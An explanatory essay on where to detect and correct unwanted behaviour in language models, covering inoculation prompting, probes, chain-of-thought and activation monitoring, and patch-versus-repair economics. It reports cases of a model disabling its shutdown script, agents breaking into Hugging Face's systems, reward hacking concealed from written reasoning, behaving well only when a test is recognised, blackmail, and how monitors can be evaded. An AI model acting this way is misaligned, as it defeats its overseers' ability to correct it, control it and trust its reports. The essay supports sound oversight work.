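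Wichers and colleagues compared instructions used during training with instructions used afterwards. They trained a small model on conversations in which the user proposed a correct solution and the model praised it. The model learned to agree with wrong solutions too. Warning the trained model that the user might be mistaken helped only a little, even with the best of seven wordings. Most of the instructions used during training, which said the user was right or told the model to act as if the user were right, reduced the sycophancy more.

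The method can also work in reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which the method cut the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75% to 90%, and reports that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. *Shallow Beliefs* compared the method with synthetic documents in a smaller model. A two-sentence instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this case kept misalignment close to that of models that never learned to cheat, but about 56,000 documents with a similar message did not. On a combined misalignment score, models trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 after learning to cheat, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had neither the documents nor the instruction.

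Another replication, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit. One of them agreed that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made the result hard to interpret.

### What inoculation leaves behind

Inoculation can suppress good habits along with bad ones. If every training example includes the instruction, nothing shows the model that it should keep the wanted behaviour once the instruction is gone. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) therefore set aside the 5% of examples they knew were free of the unwanted behaviour. They paired these with varied ordinary prompts, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training, and inoculated the rest.

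*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) includes both versions in a comparison on a sports task. In the table, "unwanted" is how strongly the bad behaviour appeared when not requested, from 0 to 1, and "wanted" is how much of the good behaviour the model kept.

| Training | Qwen: unwanted | Qwen: wanted | Gemma: unwanted | Gemma: wanted | OLMo: unwanted | OLMo: wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
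| No inoculation | 0.887 | 89.7% | 0.769 | 94.5% | 0.425 | 49.5% |
| Every example inoculated | 0.285 | 19.3% | 0.194 | 14.3% | 0.424 | 25.8% |
| Clean examples left out of inoculation | 0.137 | 96.2% | 0.124 | 77.0% | 0.244 | 48.5% |

Plain inoculation removed most of the wanted behaviour in Qwen and Gemma, and it did not reduce the unwanted behaviour in OLMo. In all three models, the newer version left more of the wanted behaviour and less of the unwanted behaviour. But it depends on choosing the clean examples carefully. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that mistaking bad examples for clean ones made the unwanted behaviour much more common, while mistaking clean examples for bad ones had little effect on it.

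The developer also has to know which behaviour to name, and small changes in wording can matter. In the sycophancy experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Wichers and colleagues found that instructions usually inoculated better if they produced more of the behaviour before training, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. This is a problem for seriously harmful behaviour, because a model may refuse the request. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often failed to produce the harmful behaviour, and suggests refusal as a possible reason.

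Even successful inoculation can leave the behaviour in the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When asked its name in that format, the ordinarily trained model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. The researchers trained other copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these copies rarely or never gave that answer without a system prompt, but gave it almost every time when the training instruction was restored. Some copies also gave it in up to 90% of replies when instructed "When roleplaying, be funny!", and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the answer back.

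An operator could therefore trigger the behaviour by accident with a prompt meant to prevent it. In another of the experiments, a model was trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the original instruction, it misbehaved on unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% of the time if it had written them itself. Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped. Both changes bring the experiments closer to reinforcement learning, which may partly explain why inoculation worked better in Anthropic's study.

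Developers can't test every prompt an operator might write, and similar wording is an unreliable guide to which ones are risky. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the model's internal state was a better guide in Qwen models. Prompts that brought back more of the behaviour tended to put the model in a state closer to the one it had been in during inoculated training. The finding is a correlation and covers two behaviours and two model sizes, but it suggests that developers could use internal activity to choose which prompts to test.

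## Monitoring: where a behaviour is easiest to detect

A good place to detect a behaviour need not be one of its causes, just as a thermometer can reveal a fever without causing it. For example, the earlier section on steering described features that recognise a word but don't produce it. A monitor only needs a reading that reliably accompanies the behaviour and is easy enough to take.

Anthropic had a case of this while testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or Chinese. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post, describes a distressed late-night message that mentioned vodka and got a reply in Russian. The researchers used a tool that turns internal activity into text, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced. The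 clue was in its descriptions of the activity before the reply, which repeatedly mentioned that the user's first language was Russian, even before the word "vodka" appeared. The researchers then found the cause in the training data, where someone had translated the prompts of some examples into English but left the responses in the original language.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. The main places to look are the model's replies, the reasoning it writes before replying, and its internal activity.

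### Replies

Monitoring only the replies is easiest to set up, because the operator already has them. But it can miss a dangerous reply when the danger depends on the question. "Yes, that's fine" is a harmless answer to most questions but a dangerous one to the question about warfarin and ibuprofen.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports this weakness in Anthropic's earlier monitors for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier read the prompt and another read only the reply. When a single classifier read the reply together with the prompt instead, testers trying to break the safeguards found serious failures less than half as often per attempt. The comparison rests on only 13 failures in the old system and 2 in the new one. The new system also needed 50% more computing power.

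Cost is the main drawback of having one language model read another's text. The first published version of Anthropic's system added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of real requests. A monitor as capable as the model it watches can double the cost.

### Internal activity

A probe is far cheaper because the model has already done most of the work. The simplest kind multiplies each number in a token's list by a learned weight and adds up the results:

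*p = σ(w·h + b)*

Here *h* is the token's list of numbers, *w* is the list of learned weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The probe raises an alarm when *p* passes a threshold. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

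Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with Gemini models given the same requests as text. The table shows two of the probes and one of the models.

| Monitor | Ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long inputs missed | Attacks over several turns missed |
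|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, averaged over all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Probe the team selected | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The simple probe fails on long inputs because averaging dilutes the signal. Suppose harmless tokens score −1 and harmful ones score 5. If 100 of an input's 900,000 tokens are harmful, the average is still about −1. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, which would be 5. Taking the highest score can also cause false alarms, since a longer input has more chances of a stray high value. One probe that used the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of harmless long inputs.

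The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. It flagged fewer harmless security questions than Gemini 2.5 Flash but missed more attacks that built up over a conversation. Using the probe for clear cases and passing the uncertain 8% to a language model gave fewer errors than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide.

A probe that monitors a reply as the model writes it is also harder to train, because the training labels apply to whole exchanges and a harmful exchange may begin exactly like a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm on the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each token's error by the exponential of the token's score, so a token scoring 3 counts about 400 times as much as one scoring −3. The probe can then rate the beginning as harmless and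 still learn to flag harm later in the exchange.

### When nearly every alarm is false

An error rate of 0.7% looks small, but most requests to a popular assistant are innocent. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 seeks help with an attack, and that the selected probe's error rates on ordinary requests and short attacks hold in practice. Out of a million requests:

- 100 are attacks, and the probe catches about 91 of them.
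- 999,900 are ordinary requests, and the probe flags 0.7% of them, or about 6,999.

That makes 7,090 alarms, of which 98.7% are false. In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks caught and *f* the share of ordinary requests flagged:

*share of alarms that are real = bd ÷ (bd + (1 − b)f)*

With 1 attack in 100 requests, 57% of the same probe's alarms would be real. With 1 in 10,000, *f* would have to fall from 0.7% to about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be real. Accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and ordinary requests is a poor guide to the share of alarms that would be real when attacks are this rare.

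How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. Blocking 6,999 innocent customers to stop 91 attackers may be unacceptable, but checking 7,090 requests with a better monitor takes few resources. If that monitor cleared 99% of the false alarms and confirmed 90% of the real ones, about 70 false and 82 real alarms would remain. It would also miss 9 attacks that the probe had caught.

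In Anthropic's current design, a probe checks every exchange and passes some to a separate classifier. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges. The system then combined the two scores and marked 0.05% of requests for refusal. It used 3.5% as much computing power as the previous generation. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the text classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two text classifiers do. On its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

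### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, during programming tasks. GPT-4o could catch far more reward hacking (shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task) this way than by reading only the model's actions and outputs. But if a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token reply, a monitor that reads both has to read 21 times as much text as one that reads only the reply.

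Written reasoning can also give early warning, because a plan may appear in it before the model acts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but the monitor wasn't running. OpenAI was judging its own product in hindsight, and its conclusion doesn't establish how many false alarms the team would have had to handle.

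The reasoning may also be misleading. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models learned to cheat while their reasoning described solving the problem honestly. This happened when training included a penalty for drifting from the original model, although the penalty was not intended to hide the cheating. Presumably the penalty kept the reasoning close to its original wording while the reward changed the solutions.

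### A penalty that reached the reasoning

When a developer finds shortcuts by reading a model's reasoning, penalising the model for mentioning them can favour shortcuts it doesn't mention. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average and a shortcut earns 1, whether or not the model mentions it. With a penalty of 0.5 for mentioning a shortcut, an openly discussed one earns 0.5, less than honest work, but a silent one still earns 1.

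Google accidentally applied such a penalty to a model's written reasoning. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the related vocabulary appeared, fell by 61%. But features of the solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

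If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the reasoning didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. A developer tracking the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. Even at the start, a monitor that interpreted the reasoning perfectly would have missed about one shortcut in nine.

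This was one small run, but the vocabulary stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop.

### Keeping one source of evidence out of training

A developer can still use the reasoning to find a problem and repair it elsewhere, for example by fixing the grader that the shortcuts exploit. If no reward has ever depended on the reasoning, a fall in mentions of shortcuts is fairly good evidence that the model takes fewer of them. Once a reward does depend on it, the model may only have stopped mentioning them, as training on blackmail scenarios can improve the blackmail score without fixing the wider problem. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the accidental penalty as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

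Leaving a good signal unused also has drawbacks, and developers who train on internal signals have a serious argument for doing so. *CoT Monitoring* found that adding its monitor to the reward made agents more capable and better aligned, as long as the training pressure was low. Internal activity may also be a safer target than written reasoning. A model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning without changing its behaviour, but it computes its answer from its internal activity, so changing that activity should often change the behaviour. Several published methods already train on internal activity, including those that helped O'Brien and colleagues' models resist dangerous information in the prompt.

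The strength of this reply depends on how closely the reading is linked to the behaviour. Che and Li's feature for unfamiliar names tracked whether a model lacked information, but it had little effect on whether the model answered. Training could probably change such a reading without changing the behaviour. A probe can therefore be an excellent detector but a bad training target, and we can't use its accuracy before training to tell which signals are safe to train on.

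The amount of training pressure also matters. With Goodfire's tool, people make a few decisions about which training examples to change, based on internal activity. A reward calculated from a probe influences every update, so the model has many more chances to learn whatever scores well on the probe. A developer who accepts that risk could still monitor the model with a different kind of evidence that isn't used in training. A second probe on the same activity would be a weak choice, because a model that learns to evade the first might well evade the second too.

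### Turning activity into text

Written reasoning may become less informative even if nobody trains on it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, Anthropic, 3 December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes it more urgent to develop monitors that read internal activity.

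Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain completely how a neural network works by splitting it into understandable parts and describing how they interact. This proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating the network's activity into text has been more successful, and Anthropic now monitors its products using systems based on such tools.

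Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version uses two copies of the model. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a short description, and the second tries to recover the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered list matches the original, so the description has to carry information about what the numbers represent. Unlike a probe, this method can reveal something nobody thought to look for. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method showed that the model sometimes internally represented its situation as a test without saying so.

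But the training rewards descriptions for helping the second copy recover the numbers, not directly for being true. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods, such as searching the training data for the cause of the Russian replies. Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools also need a lot of compute, because describing the activity at one token means running a model as large as the one being monitored, and a 100-token description of every token would mean generating 100 times as much text as the reply. A developer would do better to use them on a sample of exchanges, or on those that a probe has already flagged.

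## How to choose where to oversee

A monitor can show the pharmacy that its assistant gives dangerous advice about warfarin, but someone still has to decide where to fix the fault. The pharmacy could rewrite its system prompt this afternoon. The developer could add post-training this month or change the pretraining text of its next model. Some people would fix the fault at its source, others would act wherever a change has been shown to work, and others would patch the current model and fix the source in the next one.

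### Correcting the source

A patch leaves the cause in place, so the behaviour can return in any situation the patch doesn't cover. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applies this argument to dangerous knowledge. Developers can put filters on a model, but people can trick it in a huge number of ways, and developers learn of each one only when somebody finds it. If developers could see inside the model, they might be able to block all the tricks systematically.

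*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal post by an OpenAI researcher, extends the argument to future models. It compares a correction that nobody understands to fixing a program by changing settings until it works again. Nobody can tell when such a fix will stop working, but someone who knows why a correction works may get a warning before it fails. One commenter adds that using a warning signal to correct a model encourages the model to hide the problem, and that a deeper understanding would let developers correct it "at the root".

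Neither text describes a product that a developer repaired in this way, and Amodei argues more for diagnosing problems than for repairing them in any particular place. He imagines developers using interpretability as doctors use an MRI scanner, to find a disease, prescribe a drug and check its progress. But a treatment can work without removing the cause, as the diet for phenylketonuria does. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. According to Lindsey's December 2026 update on priorities at Anthropic, the company's interpretability team has since turned from seeking complete explanations to work that could be useful sooner.

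Workplace safety has a more established version of the policy. The *Hierarchy of Controls* from the CDC, the US public health agency, ranks five kinds of protection from most to least effective. The last column gives rough equivalents for the pharmacy.

| Control | Workplace example | Equivalent for the pharmacy's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Send all questions about drug combinations to a pharmacist |
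| Substitution | Use plant-based ink instead of solvent-based ink | Use a model with better medical training |
| Engineering controls | Install ventilation or a barrier | Check every reply automatically |
| Administrative controls | Train workers and rotate jobs | Have staff review a sample of conversations |
| Protective equipment | Wear gloves or a respirator | Tell customers to confirm answers with a doctor |

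The hierarchy fits AI well on how much effort controls take. According to the CDC, elimination and substitution can be the hardest controls to add to an existing process, but may be the simplest and cheapest at the design stage. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues' data filter added less than 1% to the computation for training, but a developer who decides to filter the data after training has to train a new model.

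It is a weaker argument for changing the earliest component. In workplace safety, the source is the hazardous material or task, which may be easy to remove. Safety+Health, a trade magazine, describes an accident inquiry that looked at a worker's training and protective equipment, and the magazine asks whether the worker needed to take the sample at all. The pharmacy could likewise ask whether its assistant needs to discuss drug combinations. If not, it could remove that task without changing the model.

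The CDC also favours the top three levels of its hierarchy of controls because they work without much human effort. An output check also needs little human effort, even though it comes last, where a factory would use gloves and masks. Removing a chemical also removes the risk of inhaling it, but a model trained without bad examples still has to choose how to act. Tice and colleagues' filtered model still chose many misaligned actions, and adding good examples helped more than filtering out bad ones.

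### Acting wherever a change works

The case for this policy is that explanations are incomplete and have often been little help in deciding how to fix a model. Tracing where a model stored a fact hardly helped Hase and colleagues choose where to edit it, and the model whose sign errors were most precisely located was the hardest to steer. A developer might do better to try several changes and keep whichever one passes a good test.

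Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the company's interpretability team changed direction. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, expecting classifiers built on their features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. The team now recommends choosing a task with a measurable result and trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's reasoning.

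Its main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers suppressed this recognition with a steering direction derived from a single pair of prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. They only partly understood what was happening inside the model, and writing tests too realistic for it to recognise would have been very difficult.

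The steering exposed the misbehaviour but didn't correct it. It also relied on some diagnosis, because the researchers had to know that the model was recognising tests before they could choose what to suppress. Other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it blackmail anyone, so the measured blackmail rate depends on the direction chosen.

Sometimes a developer cannot practically change the source of a problem. Google DeepMind describes a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, who wanted a model to ignore a misleading cue that appeared in every training example. They left the data unchanged and, during training, removed the directions representing unwanted concepts from the model's internal activity. The same method can prevent emergent misalignment.

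### The cheapest cost avoider

Accident law has long separated the question of what caused a harm from the question of who should prevent it. *Causation and Foreseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) describes how early economists of law argued that an accident requires both an injurer and a victim, so causation alone can't settle who should pay. In 1970, Guido Calabresi proposed that courts should hold liable whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost, which gives that party a reason to prevent the next one. His rule also ranks Collingwood's handles, the conditions someone can control, by the cost of using them.

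An older rule, from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Someone is negligent if they omit a precaution when:

*B < P × L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident and *L* is the loss if it happens. If safety glass costs €2,000 and avoids a 1% chance of a €500,000 injury, it prevents an expected loss of €5,000, so leaving it out is negligent. Calabresi wanted courts to decide only who was in the best position to make this calculation and act on the result, rather than make it themselves.

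In *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, Pardolesi and Tassone report a case from Venice in which a girl fell against the glass wall of a school gym and was badly hurt. The court held the education authorities liable because it thought the cost should fall on whoever was best placed to control the risk. The school fitted unbreakable glass only after the accident. The girl's fall explains her injury as much as the glass does, but it was possible to see that stronger glass would have helped without finding out why she fell.

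The principle points to different parties for different AI harms. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that developers are generally the least-cost avoiders because they choose the training data, model design and safeguards. Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* argues that a financial firm using a general-purpose model is much better placed than the developer to prevent breaches of securities law, because the firm has its own compliance team. Both can be right. Similarly, the pharmacy knows which medicines it sells and can send difficult questions to its pharmacists, but only the developer can correct a fault that appears in many companies' products.

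The analogy is weaker for choosing an actual repair. A cheap change doesn't help if it can't reduce failures enough, as with the invented instruction that left 20 failures when the operator could accept only 10. A developer can also combine several changes, while a court looking for the single cheapest avoider has to choose one party. Unlike parts of a model, people also respond to liability. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A liability rule that encourages the cheapest repair could therefore make faults harder to find.

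### Patching now and correcting the next model

Patching first reduces the harm while people look for the cause. A developer that releases models regularly can then correct the data or rewards in its next model, without paying for an extra training run. Similarly, the CDC says employers must provide protective equipment while better controls are under development, but should not rely on it alone when those controls are available. OpenAI followed this order in responding to GPT-4o's sycophancy. It changed the prompt within hours, restored older weights over the next day and promised to change its training.

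Once a patch stops the complaints, the repair is easier to postpone and may never happen. The patch can also hide whether a repair worked, because the new model may behave well only while the old instruction is still in its prompt. A developer should therefore test the new model with the patch removed. An operator who adds an instruction for every fault may also end up with a prompt so long that the model rarely follows all of it.

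### What decides between them

A patch can be ruled out immediately if, even at its best, it would leave more failures than are tolerable. But two modest measures together may meet a limit that neither meets alone. If an instruction reduces failures from 40 to 20 in 100 conversations, and an output check catches 90% of those 20, 2 remain. This assumes the check catches failures that get past the instruction as reliably as it catches others. If it catches only half of the 20, 10 remain.

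It also matters whether someone will try to undo the correction. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a forum post, argues that redesigning a product to prevent users' mistakes is often efficient, because the maker does it once and users no longer have to be constantly careful. Redesigning it to prevent deliberate misuse is often inefficient, because an intelligent attacker can adapt to the new design and the maker can't respond. This is the situation with an open model that people have already downloaded. A company that runs its own model can respond, often by updating a filter the same day, so quick patches remain useful against attackers. For the open model, the correction has to survive further training, and even filtering the original training data may make an attacker's work only slightly harder.

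When a problem is urgent, a prompt or an output check has an advantage, since new training takes days or months. But the quick patch needn't be the final repair, because urgency doesn't make the cause any less likely to return.

Fixing a problem at its source becomes more attractive as more models inherit the cause. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates by early May 2025. OpenAI makes such updates by further training a pretrained base model. A fault in the base model can affect every update built on it, and a faulty reward can affect every update that reuses it.

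Finally, the choice depends on how certain the diagnosis is. If the diagnosis is wrong, writing an instruction wastes an afternoon, but a new training run can waste months.

### When a source repair pays for itself

Suppose a patch costs 20 units at every release, because the developer has to adapt and retest it each time, while a source repair costs 150 units once. Patching would cost 140 units over seven releases and 160 over eight, so the repair becomes cheaper at the eighth release.

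This counts only what the developer spends. Now suppose that the failures remaining after the patch do 30 units of harm per release, and those remaining after the repair do 5. Then:

*break-even number of releases = R ÷ (p + h₁ − h₂)*

Here *R* is the cost of the repair, *p* is the cost of the patch per release, and *h₁* and *h₂* are the harm that remains with the patch and with the repair. The result is 150 ÷ (20 + 30 − 5), or about 3.3, so the repair is now cheaper from the fourth release.

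| Releases | Patch, spending only | Repair, spending only | Patch, with harm | Repair, with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 150 | 50 | 155 |
| 3 | 60 | 150 | 150 | 165 |
| 4 | 80 | 150 | 200 | 170 |
| 5 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 175 |
| 8 | 160 | 150 | 400 | 190 |

Over five releases, the number of major updates GPT-4o received, the choice depends on whether the developer counts the remaining harm. If customers suffer most of that harm, a developer that considers only its own budget will keep patching for too long.

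Residual harm can also favour the patch. If the patch leaves 5 units of harm per release and the repair leaves 30, the divisor becomes 20 + 5 − 30 = −5. The repair then never recovers the original 150 units, because each release adds 5 more units with the repair than with the patch. A repair could leave this much harm if the developer deleted some bad training data but the model had learned the same behaviour elsewhere.

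If a source repair isn't ready until the third release, the developer has to patch the first two anyway. With the original figures for harm, that costs 100 units under either plan. The repair then takes four releases to recover its cost, so patching first and repairing later becomes cheaper than patching indefinitely at the sixth release. A developer that expects to retire the product before then should only patch it.

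Doubt about the cause delays the break-even point further. Suppose the repair is ready at once, but the diagnosis has only a 50% chance of being right, and a repair based on a wrong diagnosis achieves nothing. The expected saving per release falls from 45 units to 22.5, so on average the repair pays for itself only at the seventh release. If a trial costing 10 units could show beforehand whether the diagnosis was right, the break-even point would return to the fourth release, because the developer would pay for the repair only if it would work.

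Real trials are less conclusive, and the calculation assumes that a single repair lasts. A developer that reuses its models' outputs as training data could bring the fault back and would then have to repeat the repair.

### What a diagnosis is worth when the repair is elsewhere

A diagnosis can save work even if nobody changes the part it identifies. If it narrows ten candidate components to three, testing every combination takes 8 runs instead of 1,024.

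Google DeepMind gives an example of an even shorter search. In a test environment, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved mathematics problems after being told that it would be shut down when it asked for the next one. Complying would leave the remaining problems unsolved, and the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script instead. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by having to both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. After reading a few pages of reasoning, they didn't need to investigate the weights or rewards.

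A diagnosis can also indicate where a behaviour will recur, provided it identifies something that raises the chance of failure. Ben-Shahar illustrates this with an American case from 1899, in which a tree fell on a speeding streetcar. Speeding was a cause of the accident, because at the speed limit the streetcar would have been somewhere else when the tree fell. But driving faster does not make a falling tree more likely to hit a streetcar, so enforcing the speed limit would not prevent similar accidents. Similarly, a customer's exact wording may explain one dangerous reply without making such replies more likely in general, in which case forbidding that wording would achieve almost nothing.

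Diagnosing the cause of a behaviour matters for later models too. OpenAI's goblins show that a reward can keep producing a habit that an instruction suppresses, and Anthropic's blackmail tests show that a gap in post-training may reappear wherever the training has no relevant examples. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei hopes that understanding a model's mechanisms will eventually let developers predict its behaviour in situations they can't test, just as opening a watch that still keeps time can reveal a part that is about to fail. For now, a diagnosis is more useful for deciding which situations to test.

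Diagnosis might also help before a release. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* suggests that better tools could have traced the vague unease of OpenAI's expert testers to specific changes in GPT-4o before OpenAI released the sycophantic version. This is speculation in hindsight from a company that sells such tools. But a tool that helped the testers say what was wrong could have changed the decision to release.

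### A procedure

The following steps let evidence about each change decide where to act, and they use a diagnosis to shorten the search.

1. **Set the target.** Decide on the highest acceptable failure rate, the acceptable side effects and the deadline. The target determines how much testing is necessary. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the developer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. Confirming a limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, while 100 such tests rule out only rates above about 3%.

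2. **List what can still be changed.** Write down who can make each change and when it would take effect. The pharmacy can change its prompt, add an output check or stop the assistant from answering some questions. The developer can add training now and change the data for its next model. Include removing the risky task, which an investigation focused on the model may overlook.

3. **Run a small trial at each candidate.** Start with the cheapest change, and compare it with an equal effort somewhere else, such as rewriting random training examples or steering in a random direction. Without that comparison, a success may be mistaken for proof of the diagnosis. Small trial pushes predicted the effects of stronger steering much better than static measurements did, but only on the same questions. For training data, a short run on a smaller model can serve as a first trial, although a larger model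 may respond differently.

4. **Measure the ceiling and the side effects.** Increase the effort until the failure rate stops falling, or until the side effects become unacceptable. For the pharmacy, that means trying several instructions and counting how often each one makes the assistant refuse a harmless question. Drop any change that can't meet the target alone or in combination. Then use the remaining costs and harms in the break-even calculation.

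5. **Test in unfamiliar situations.** Use cases that had no part in designing the correction, including long conversations and deliberate attempts to undo it. The pharmacy could ask about medicines that its new instruction doesn't mention. The developer should also check whether the model is behaving well because it recognises the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

6. **Keep an independent means of detection.** After choosing a correction, reserve some evidence that nobody uses to train the model or tune the patch. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector which recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception. If the pharmacy adjusts its prompt until an automatic checker stops raising alarms, it should have a pharmacist read some of the conversations that the checker passed.
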